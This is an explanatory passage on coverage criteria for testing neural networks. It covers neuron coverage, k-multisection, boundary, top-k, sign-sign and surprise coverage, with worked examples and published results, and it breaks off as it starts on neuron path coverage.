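# Neuron coverage and other internal-state coverage criteria for testing neural networks

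## From program coverage to neuron coverage

A coverage criterion for neural networks scores a set of test inputs by how much of a network's internal activity they exercise. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers have since the 1960s measured how much of a program's code their tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep learning with *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Many variants followed, and researchers still disagree about whether a high score indicates good tests.

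### Coverage of a program

Suppose a bus company computes its fares with the program below. The company wants passengers aged 100 or over to travel free.

```
1  def fare(age, km):
2      price = 1.50 + 0.20 * km
3      if age >= 100:
4          price = -price
5      return price
```

Line 4 should set the price to zero, but it gives centenarians a negative fare. A tester tries three passengers, aged 8, 35 and 70, and all three fares are correct. These inputs are the *test suite*. They run lines 2, 3 and 5 but not line 4, so *statement coverage*, the share of statements that at least one test runs, is three out of four (line 1 only names the function). *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces. The decision on line 3 can be true or false, and the suite only makes it false, so branch coverage is 50%. Branch coverage is the stricter measure because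 a single test with a passenger aged 101 runs every line, which gives full statement coverage, but never makes the decision false, so branch coverage is still 50%.

No test has run line 4, so no test can have revealed a fault there. Line 3 gives the condition for reaching line 4, so the tester knows what kind of input to try next. Random inputs can take a very long time to meet such a condition. Pei and colleagues give the example of a faulty branch that runs only when the input equals the hexadecimal value deadbeef. If the input is 32 bits long, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching that branch.

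High coverage doesn't show that a program is free of faults. A test with a passenger aged 101 runs line 4, but if the tester doesn't check the fare, the fault goes unnoticed even at 100% coverage. If the programmer then repairs line 4 but mistypes line 3 as `age > 100`, tests at 35 and 101 cover every line and both branches, yet a passenger aged exactly 100 is still wrongly charged. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) write on Google's testing blog that low coverage guarantees that large areas of a product are untested, while high coverage guarantees only that some test executed the lines. They describe 60% as "acceptable" and 90% as "exemplary", but call it an open research question whether code coverage alone reduces defects. The link between coverage and the number of faults was therefore unsettled even in conventional software testing, from which neural network testers borrowed the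 measure.

### Neurons, activations and thresholds

A neural network consists of *layers* of simple computing units called *neurons*. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most popular function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others alone:

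activation = max(0, bias + sum of (weight × activation in the previous layer))

A neuron's *activation* is the value it computes for a given input. The layers between input and output are the *hidden layers*. In an image classifier, the input layer holds pixel values, each output neuron stands for one label, and the label with the largest output is the network's answer. Training sets the weights and biases through many small adjustments that reduce the error on example data.

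Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, work through a toy network with two input numbers and two hidden layers of three neurons each. With their weights, and all biases at zero, two of their inputs produce these activations:

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 |

To compute neuron coverage, the tester picks a threshold *t* and counts:

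NC = (number of neurons with activation above *t* on at least one input of the suite) / (number of neurons)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all inputs" instead of "at least one input", but the paper's experiments use "at least one". With a threshold of 0, the input (0, 1) covers four of the six hidden neurons. Adding (0, −1) covers the other two, so the two tests reach 100% coverage. With a threshold of 5, the same two tests cover two of the six neurons.

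Language models also consist of layers, but their input is text. The model receives the text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of activations, the *hidden state*, for each token. A prompt of a hundred tokens therefore yields a hundred hidden states per layer, and any definition of coverage for a language model has to specify how to use them.

### Failures, faults and the oracle problem

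The line `price = -price` is a *fault*, a defect in the program. When a 101-year-old passenger travels ten kilometres and is charged −3.50, that is a *failure*, an input on which the output is wrong. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a chain in which a fault produces an error inside the system, and the error becomes a failure if it spreads far enough. A tester who reports negative fares for forty centenarians has found forty failures, all caused by the same fault.

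Neural network failures are easy to demonstrate. Pei and colleagues show a driving network that correctly steers left on one photograph of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Many failures of this kind come from *adversarial inputs*, which someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model err. In *red-teaming*, people or programs search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

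Faults are much harder to locate in a neural network than in a program, because they may not be in a line of code. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, note that the defect may be in the training data, the design of the model or the code that implements either, and that combining data and model adds more possible locations. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues planted a known fault by relabelling 30% of the nines as ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and training a network on the result. Each nine that the network reads as a one is a failure, and the false labels are the fault. The researchers recovered 95.6% of the false labels by looking for the training images most similar to the failing ones.

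Usually nobody has that knowledge. Pei and colleagues themselves warn that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same root cause, and the same is presumably true of a thousand paraphrases of one jailbreak. This matters for anyone testing a coverage criterion against faults, because a study can directly count only failures.

Even counting failures requires an *oracle*, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. The difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour is called the "test oracle problem". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck for automated testing, because a human has to judge the outputs when there is no automatic oracle. A price list is enough to check the bus fares, but a person has to look at each photograph. Some inputs are difficult even for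 an expert, such as the executable files mentioned by Pei and colleagues, which a security professional can hardly classify as malicious or harmless without running them.

Researchers have mostly worked around this problem with substitute oracles. One assumes that a small enough change to an image should not change its label, so the altered image inherits the original's label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines only this oracle, because all the testing approaches it reviews relate to this kind of robustness. A "bug" in this literature is therefore very often an adversarial input, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. Sun and colleagues state that they use adversarial examples as a proxy for bugs.

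*DeepXplore* instead runs several networks built for the same task and treats any disagreement on an input as a likely failure of at least one of them. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that this method misses failures when all the networks make the same mistake, and that it flags some correct answers as failures. The method also needs several good networks for the same task, which a tester may not have.

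A coverage score, by contrast, requires no oracle. The tester can compute it on unlabelled inputs, from activations that the network produces anyway. This is probably a large part of its appeal.

### Why code coverage is useless for a trained network

Ordinary code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the program that runs the network executes the same loop of multiplications and additions whatever the network has learned. It runs the same code for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a truck, and only the numbers differ. Sekhon and Fleming make the strong claim that the code holds no information about how the network decides.

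Pei and colleagues checked this on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. They drew ten random inputs from each test set and measured which lines of the Python code ran and which neurons became active. They counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.75. Where layers had different output ranges, they first rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, so a neuron in a rescaled layer counted only if its output fell in the top quarter of that layer's range.

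| Data | Line coverage, all three networks | Neuron coverage, by network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Driving video | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| PDF files, some malicious | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Android apps, some malicious | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

Ten inputs ran all of the code in every network but activated at most about a third of the neurons. For most of the networks, a single random input was enough to run all of the code. Line coverage had reached *saturation*, meaning that the score was so near its maximum that further tests could not change it. This seems to me a conclusive argument against code coverage, because a measure that gives almost any test suite a full score cannot help anyone choose between two suites.

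Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a "significantly better metric" for how comprehensive a test suite is, but their table shows only that the score has room to rise. The share of all possible pixel colours that a test suite contains would also start low and climb slowly, but nobody would expect increasing it to reveal faults.

How much further neuron coverage can rise also depends on the threshold. With the threshold set to 0, Sekhon and Fleming needed only two inputs to reach 100% coverage on LeNet-1, a 52-neuron digit classifier among the fifteen networks. They found many more failures after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage also depends on which inputs are chosen. At the same threshold, ten random images averaged only 30.5% across LeNet-1 and two larger related networks. Even at a threshold of 0.75, the complete test set of PDF files gave 100% coverage, while all 10,000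 digit test images gave between 57.7% and 83.6%.

### How far the analogy goes

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as the counterpart of a program statement. In a program, each statement transforms the output of earlier statements and passes the result to later ones. Pei and colleagues observe that neurons do the same with the outputs of earlier neurons. If each neuron has learned to detect something different, then a neuron that stays inactive throughout testing would correspond to a rule that the tests have not exercised.

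There is some evidence that activations track what a network has learned. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them on average. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. The difference is real, but it concerns the variety of digits in a test suite, which a tester could get more easily by including all ten.

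The analogy with program coverage is weakest in two places. First, a program's branch is either taken or not, whereas a neuron's activation is a matter of degree. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron that outputs 0.74 counts as uncovered even though it passes nearly as much to the next layer as one that outputs 0.76. Second, an uncovered neuron may have contributed to every output the tester saw, whereas an unexecuted line contributed to none of them.

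The analogy between lines of code and neurons is also weak because a neuron's purpose is harder to identify. In the fare program, a programmer wrote line 4 to handle centenarians, and line 3 states that condition. A neuron gets its role from training, and no line of code states when it becomes active. Pei and colleagues illustrate their idea with neurons labelled "Nose" and "Red", but say in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. So a tester who finds an inactive neuron often cannot tell what kind of input is missing, or whether any realistic input would activate it.

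Their illustration also shows a gap in the measure. They imagine a network that misclassifies a clown as a car because the picture activates "Nose" and "Red" together, a combination that random testing would rarely produce. But a suite with one red car and one ordinary face activates the two neurons on separate inputs, so neuron coverage counts both as covered even though no input tests them together.

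### Two claims to test

Neuron coverage inherits two claims from program coverage, and they need to be tested separately. The first is that coverage shows what has gone untested. This is sound for programs, and in *Test Coverage* the software engineer Martin Fowler argues that coverage is useful for this reason, though he considers the percentage of little value as a measure of how good the tests are. For networks, the claim holds only if an inactive neuron corresponds to some behaviour that the tests have missed.

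The other claim is that more coverage means more faults found. Huang and colleagues reason that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, leaving a lower chance of undetected bugs. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still makes much the same argument from statement coverage to neuron coverage, although *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) had reported that many such criteria are insensitive to how well a test suite detects defects.

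## Choosing a criterion that counts neurons one by one

Before computing coverage, a tester has to decide what counts as exercising a neuron. For neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues used a single threshold. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five alternatives based on a neuron's usual range or its rank within its layer. Sun and colleagues adapted a rule from avionics software testing to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. These criteria can give very different scores to the same tests.

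Suppose a layer has four neurons, and a test suite of three inputs produces these activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

### Neuron coverage (NC)

NC is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one input. With a threshold of 0.5, inputs A and B cover neurons 1 and 4, and input C covers neuron 2, so NC is 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, the inputs cover only neuron 1, so NC is 25%.

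If "for all" replaces "at least one", as in the formula printed in *DeepXplore*, inputs A and B score 50% at a threshold of 0.5, since neurons 1 and 4 exceed 0.5 on both. Adding input C lowers the score to 0%, because no neuron exceeds 0.5 on all three. A coverage score shouldn't fall when a tester adds a test. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, list this property, called monotonicity, among the core principles of coverage criteria. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) correctly uses "there exists" in the definition, but *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* still printed "for all" in 2025.

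The score can also depend on whether a neuron counts as covered when its activation equals the threshold. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which applies several of these criteria to machine-learning-driven neurostimulation, counts it. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so under this rule a threshold of 0 would give any ReLU network 100% coverage after a single input. In the example, NC would rise from 75% to 100%.

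The definition gives no guidance on which threshold to use. Pei and colleagues themselves used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. Usman, Sun and colleagues measured the effect in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, using the standard test set for each network:

| Network | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
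| ResNet20 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |
| TinyTaxiNet (runway images) | 67.7% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 52.9% |

On ResNet20, the neuron coverage (NC) score is useless for comparing large test suites at any of the thresholds up to 0.5, and it drops by 85 percentage points between 0.5 and 0.75. A tester who reports only one threshold could therefore describe the same tests as nearly complete or badly lacking. It's better to compute NC at several thresholds and compare suites at one where the score can still rise.

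NC is the easiest of these criteria to compute, because the tester runs each test once, stores one yes-or-no value per neuron and doesn't need the training data. Its score also stops rising after the fewest tests. On one digit classifier, Usman and colleagues found 100% coverage at a threshold of 0 even when all 800 test images showed the same digit. On LeNet-5, a larger digit classifier, a tenth of the test set reached the same top score as the whole set. NC is therefore most useful as a quick first check, mainly for finding neurons that the tests never activate.

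### Neurons that never fire

Neuron 3 in the example outputs zero on all three inputs, and the tester can't tell why from the NC of 75%. The neuron may be dead, meaning that its weights and bias keep it at zero for every input the network could receive. In that case no test can cover it, and 75% is the highest NC this layer can reach. Or it may respond to something the three inputs lack, such as a seven with a bar through it, in which case the tester should add such an input.

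Usman and colleagues found this problem in a small network, where no test covered one of the neurons. They conclude that either the network doesn't need the neuron, so a developer can remove it, or the test set hasn't properly tested it. The problem also occurs in TinyTaxiNet, which estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line. About a third of its neurons never produced an output above zero on 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues take the network's low coverage scores as a sign that the test set may be insufficient, but a network with many dead neurons would also score low on a good test set.

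The tester can settle some of these cases with the training data. If a training image activates neuron 3, the neuron isn't dead, and the image is a clue to what kind of test is missing. If no training image activates it, the tester can search for an artificial input that does, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Pei and colleagues found some neurons in fully connected layers "very hard to activate". They left those layers out when timing how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage, so their 100% covers only part of each network.

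### Scaling activations within a layer

A threshold of 0.75 may be high for one layer and low for another, which is why Pei and colleagues rescaled some layers. Their formula is:

scaled activation = (activation − smallest in the layer) / (largest in the layer − smallest in the layer)

The smallest and largest values come from the same layer on the same input, as the formula in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) makes explicit. In the four-neuron example, scaling gives:

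| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.75, NC is now 75% instead of 25%, although neither the network nor the tests have changed.

Scaling has two side effects. First, the most active neuron in a layer always gets a scaled value of 1, however weakly it responds. An input that produced 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01 would cover neuron 2. Second, whether a neuron counts as active depends on the other neurons in its layer. On input A, neuron 4 scales to 0.72 and falls below the threshold. If neuron 1 had output 0.80 instead of 0.90, neuron 4 would have scaled to 0.81 and counted as covered, with its activation unchanged at 0.65.

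Dividing each neuron's activation by that neuron's own usual range avoids both effects. The tester has to measure the range first, usually by running the whole training set through the network, a step called *profiling*.

### K-multisection coverage (KMNC)

Ma and colleagues record each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. They call the range between these values the neuron's "major function region" and divide it into *k* equal sections.

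KMNC = (number of sections that at least one input reaches, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons)

Suppose every neuron in the example has a range of 0 to 1, and *k* is 5. Neuron 1 reaches two sections, the lowest and the highest. Neuron 2 reaches three, neuron 3 reaches one and neuron 4 reaches two. Together they reach 8 of the 20 sections, so KMNC is 40%.

Neuron 3 is silent, but its output of zero still covers one section. If its range of 0 to 1 comes from profiling, then some training input activated it strongly, so the neuron is untested rather than dead. The tester can learn this from the profile, but not from the score of 40%. A neuron that stayed at zero for every training input would have a range of zero width, which can't be divided into sections, so the testing software needs a special rule for it.

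Each input reaches at most one section per neuron, so a suite with fewer than *k* inputs cannot achieve full coverage. The limit in the example is three sections out of five, or 60%. This matters at the settings that Ma and colleagues used, where *k* was 1,000 or 10,000. They tested digit classifiers on 10,000 images, and two much larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on 5,000 photographs. With *k* at 10,000, no set of 5,000 photographs could have scored above 50%. Their results for the unaltered test images were:

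| Criterion | LeNet-1 (52 neurons) | LeNet-5 (268) | VGG-19 (16,168) | ResNet-50 (94,059) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KMNC, *k* = 1,000 | 64.5% | 68.5% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| KMNC, *k* = 10,000 | 37.3% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| NBC | 43.3% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| SNAC | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| TKNC, *k* = 1 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 58.8% | 26.8% |
| TKNC, *k* = 3 | 92.3% | 72.4% | 81.6% | 42.3% |
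| TKNP, *k* = 1 (number of patterns) | 76 | 1,136 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

KMNC saturates much more slowly than NC, unless *k* is small. Usman and colleagues measured KMNC of 90.7% on LeNet-5 and 98.8% on ResNet20 with ten sections per neuron. A large *k* requires a lot of storage and profiling. For ResNet-50 with *k* at 10,000, the software must track about 940 million sections and profile the more than one million ImageNet images on which the network was trained.

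Equal sections are also a crude description of how a neuron behaves, because its activations may fall often in some sections and very rarely in others. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the full distribution of its activations would be more accurate, but they thought it would take too much computation for networks of practical size. KMNC is a reasonable choice for a tester who has the training data and thousands of tests and wants to know how much of the network's normal operating range those tests exercise.

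### Boundary coverage (NBC) and strong activation coverage (SNAC)

Activations outside the profiled range add nothing to KMNC. Ma and colleagues call these values the "corner-case region" and score them separately:

NBC = (neurons that exceed their highest training value + neurons that fall below their lowest) / (2 × number of neurons)

SNAC = (neurons that exceed their highest training value) / (number of neurons)

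All the activations in the example lie between 0 and 1, so both scores are 0%. If a fourth input drove neuron 1 to 1.20 and left the others within their ranges, NBC would be 1/8, or 12.5%, and SNAC would be 1/4, or 25%.

A ReLU neuron that output zero at some point during training can never fall below its lowest training value. In a network made up entirely of such neurons, NBC is always half of SNAC, so it cannot exceed 50% and adds no information to SNAC. The LeNet-5 results of Usman and colleagues appear to come from such a network. SNAC is 1.16% and NBC is exactly half of that, so no neuron fell below its training range on any of the 10,000 test images.

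Both scores need the same profiling run as KMNC, but only two stored limits per neuron. The scores depend heavily on those limits, and a single unusual training image can set one. When Ma and colleagues moved the limits outwards by half a standard deviation of each neuron's activations, NBC on LeNet-1 fell from 43.3% to 17.3%. With a full standard deviation, it fell to 8.7%.

NBC and SNAC scores rarely saturate. Ordinary test images resemble the training images, so few of them push a neuron outside the range of values it produced in training, and low scores are normal. A score near 100% would require inputs that do this to almost every neuron, and it's doubtful that realistic inputs could. The two criteria therefore suit a tester who wants to know whether unusual or artificially generated inputs cause activations not seen in training, but they are less suitable as a target for a test suite.

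Profiling also depends on sound training. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* that criteria with limits taken from training data may miss defects caused by polluted data or incomplete training. If the training set contained mislabelled or tampered images, their activations helped set the limits, so similar test images may fall within them.

### Top-k coverage (TKNC) and top-k patterns (TKNP)

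Ma and colleagues also propose two criteria that use only the ranking of neurons within a layer:

TKNC = (number of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one input) / (number of neurons)

TKNP = number of different combinations of top-*k* neurons, taken across all layers, that the suite produces

With *k* = 1, neuron 1 has the highest activation on inputs A and B, and neuron 2 has the highest on input C, so TKNC is 50% and there are two patterns. With *k* = 2, neuron 4 is also in the top two on every input, so TKNC rises to 75% while the number of patterns stays at two. With *k* = 4, every neuron is in the top four, so TKNC is 100% even though neuron 3 never fires. The tester should therefore keep *k* well below the size of the smallest layer.

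Neither criterion requires a threshold or training data, and rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect them because the ranking of its neurons stays the same. This makes TKNC convenient when layers have very different ranges or when the training data is unavailable. But some neuron always ranks highest, so an input that barely activates the layer can add as much coverage as one that activates it strongly.

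TKNC can stop rising well below 100%. On LeNet-1 with *k* = 1, it was 61.5% for the original 10,000 digits. Ma and colleagues then added 10,000 images altered to make the network err, testing four alteration methods separately. With three of them, the score stayed at 61.5%. A tester therefore cannot tell from a flat TKNC curve whether the new tests are redundant.

TKNP is the only one of Ma and colleagues' criteria that records which neurons are highly active together. A picture of a clown that puts "Nose" and "Red" at the top of their layers would produce a new pattern, even if earlier pictures had activated each neuron separately. But on large networks almost every input produces a new pattern. The 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 patterns on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, even with *k* = 1, so the score was hardly more informative than counting the photographs. On LeNet-1, 10,000 digits gave only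 76 patterns with *k* = 1 and 3,716 with *k* = 3. TKNP is most useful on small networks, for instance for choosing a varied subset of a large test suite. Other criteria, such as surprise coverage and NLC, compare activations across many neurons without reducing them to a ranking.

### Sign-sign coverage

Avionics developers test their most critical software with *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed. It requires tests in which each condition in a decision independently changes the outcome. Suppose the bus company lets passengers travel free if they are under 5 or at least 100, provided that they travel off-peak. Four tests are enough:

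| Test | Under 5 | 100 or over | Off-peak | Free travel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Sun and colleagues give the same four combinations for a rule of this form. Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. Tests 3 and 4 are needed to separate the conditions' effects. For example, tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether the passenger is under 5, so this condition must explain the different outcome.

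In the version for neural networks, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. A neuron's *sign* is positive if ReLU leaves its weighted sum unchanged, and negative if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if both neurons change sign from one input to the other and every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its sign.

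Sign-sign coverage = (number of neuron pairs in adjacent layers that some two inputs cover) / (number of such pairs)

In the four-neuron example, neurons 1, 2 and 4 are positive on all three inputs. If the sum in neuron 3 is always negative, no neuron changes sign, so the suite that scored 75% on NC scores 0% on sign-sign coverage, whatever the next layer contains.

The criterion is weaker than MC/DC in one important respect, which is visible in an example that Sun and colleagues use to explain it. In the toy network from the previous section, they compare two inputs, with these sums before ReLU:

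| Input | First hidden layer | First neuron of the second hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | −14 |

In the first hidden layer, only the first neuron changes sign, since a sum of 0 counts as positive. The neuron in the second layer also changes sign, so the two inputs cover the pair. Sun and colleagues describe such coverage as evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron, but this pair isn't good evidence of that, because the other activations can change while their signs stay fixed. If only the first neuron had switched off, the sum in the second layer would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. It fell to −14 because the second neuron's activation rose from 0 to 2 without a change of sign.

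Sign-sign coverage needs no threshold or profiling, but it takes a lot of computation. For two layers of 200 neurons each, NC covers 400 neurons and sign-sign coverage covers 40,000 pairs. Sign-sign coverage also compares pairs of inputs, and a suite of 10,000 tests contains about 50 million of them. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left the criterion out of its main study because of its "huge costs" and tried it on only one network. Usman and colleagues reduced the computation by treating groups of neurons as single units.

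The scores are usually well below 100%. They ranged from 5.8% to 44.2% on the five networks that Usman and colleagues tested with standard test sets. On another digit classifier, all six suites of 800 images scored 0%, whether they contained one digit or all ten, so the scores were no more useful for comparing the suites than if they had all been 100%.

Sekhon and Fleming add that the approach assumes a feedforward, fully connected network and doesn't extend to designs such as attention networks, which include today's language models. Sun and colleagues did apply it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The most plausible use is testing a small ReLU network in a field such as aviation, where engineers already know MC/DC and have the resources to generate tests for individual neuron pairs.

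### Comparing and reporting scores

Scores from different studies are often not comparable, even when the criterion has the same name. On LeNet-1 with the same 10,000 digit images, Ma and colleagues report an NBC of 43.3%, and Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in how neurons are counted. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and software can count each position as a separate neuron or all of them as one.

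Usman and colleagues also report a TKNC of 88.6% on LeNet-1 with *k* = 10, but only 1.0% with *k* = 1,000. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, increasing *k* can never lower the score, so at least one of these figures must come from a different measure. Testers should compare suites only on the same model with the same software, and report the threshold, scaling, value of *k* and profiling data.

The same activations can be used to compute all of the criteria, so there is little reason to compute only one. Usman and colleagues' tool, DNNCov, computes several at once, about 2.5 times as fast as computing them one after another. Large comparisons still take a lot of computation. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) used 4,150 GPU hours to compute 25 metrics on 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, although only eight of the metrics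 were coverage criteria.

DNNCov also records how many tests cover each neuron, which is useful once a score has saturated. In the four-neuron example at a threshold of 0.5, two inputs cover neuron 1 but only input C covers neuron 2. If the tester dropped input B, NC would still be 75%, but neurons 1 and 4 would each be covered by only one test.

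## Choosing a criterion that measures patterns across neurons

Neuron coverage doesn't register new combinations of neurons, such as the clown's "Nose" and "Red". There are far too many combinations for a tester to count those instead. Even if each of the 268 neurons in LeNet-5 could only be on or off, the number of possible combinations would have 81 digits.

Criteria for joint patterns reduce many neurons' activations to a few numbers. Surprise coverage uses the distance between a test's activations and those of the training data. Neuron path coverage compares the neurons that contributed most to the network's answer. Neural Coverage (NLC) measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how strongly its neurons vary together.

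Counting neurons one by one also provides little information about individual inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that k-multisection coverage (KMNC) gives the same score to each individual input whose activations all stay within their training ranges. A tester often can't tell from such scores which of two inputs is more unusual.

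### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo call the list of activations that an input produces its *activation trace*. To measure a new input's *surprise adequacy*, the tester compares its trace with those recorded from the training data. The assumption is that a network is more likely to err on inputs that differ from its training data.

Suppose a network has only the two neurons "Nose" and "Red", and labels both of the new pictures below as cars:

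| Picture | "Nose" | "Red" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face in the training data | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Car in the training data | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| New car | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Clown | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio:

DSA = (distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same label) / (distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label)

The new car is 0.1 from the training car, which is about 1.13 from the training face, so the new car's DSA is 0.09. The clown is 0.8 from the training car, so its DSA is 0.71, eight times as high. But the clown would add nothing to KMNC or boundary coverage if the test suite already contained a similar face and a similar car.

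Kim, Feldt and Yoo intend DSA to favour inputs near the boundary between two labels, but the ratio doesn't depend on direction. A picture with activations of 0.1 and 1.7, also labelled as a car, would get the same DSA as the clown, although it lies further from the face than the training car does.

DSA requires labels, so it doesn't suit a driving network that outputs a steering angle. For such networks, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA):

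LSA = −log(estimated density of training traces at the new trace)

The software estimates the density by placing a small bell-shaped curve around every training trace and averaging their heights at the new trace. If the density falls from 0.1 to 0.001, LSA rises from 2.3 to 6.9. Using all the neurons of a network would take too much computation, so the researchers apply the calculation to one layer at a time and leave out neurons whose activations barely vary.

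### From surprise to coverage

Either measure gives each input its own score. To score a whole suite, the tester chooses an upper bound and divides the range from zero to that bound into equal buckets:

surprise coverage = (number of buckets that contain at least one input's surprise score) / (number of buckets)

If the bound is 2 and there are four buckets, the new car falls in the first bucket and the clown in the second, so the two pictures have a surprise coverage of 50%.

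The bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim, Feldt and Yoo give the example of a traffic sign, which would be a surprising but irrelevant input to a classifier of animal photographs. They chose the bounds by hand, and those for LSA ranged from 5 to 2,000 across four networks. A surprise coverage score means little unless the tester also reports the bound, the number of buckets and the layer.

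Dividing surprise into buckets also discards much of the joint pattern. The clown and the picture with activations of 0.1 and 1.7 are unusual in different ways, but they fall in the same bucket. Surprise coverage therefore measures whether a suite ranges from ordinary to strange inputs, but not how many kinds of strange input it includes.

In one experiment, Kim, Feldt and Yoo started with 10,000 ordinary test images and added 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attack methods. They used a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

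| Criterion | Digits, before | Digits, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 42.7% | 45.5% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| KMNC | 68.4% | 77.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Surprise coverage (LSA) | 29.5% | 62.0% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Surprise coverage (DSA) | 46.0% | 72.3% | 66.2% | 84.1% |

Surprise coverage responded much more strongly to adversarial inputs than neuron coverage did, but that doesn't by itself show that a test suite with higher surprise coverage finds more faults.

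The choice of layer can reverse the result. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used LSA to try to separate adversarial digits from ordinary ones, and scored the separation on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For one attack, they scored 99.6% with an early layer but 38.0% with the last hidden layer, where the adversarial digits were less surprising than the ordinary ones.

They also tried using surprise to choose images for retraining. After retraining on 100 adversarial images from the least surprising quarter of the range, the digit classifier classified 15.6% of adversarial images correctly. With 100 images from the full range, it classified 28.7% correctly. The paper calls this a 77.5% improvement, though its reported accuracies give 84%. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 such comparisons.

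The individual scores may be more useful than the coverage score. In both collections, accuracy was lower on the more surprising test images, so a tester with only enough people to check a few hundred outputs could start with the most surprising inputs.

### Neuron path coverage

Surprise adequacy treats all the neurons in a trace alike, whether or not they affected the answer. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that a coverage criterion should follow the network's decisions, much as path coverage of a program follows the routes execution can take through its branches. They add that making a criterion finer doesn't solve early saturation, because the tester then needs a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger almost the same decision.

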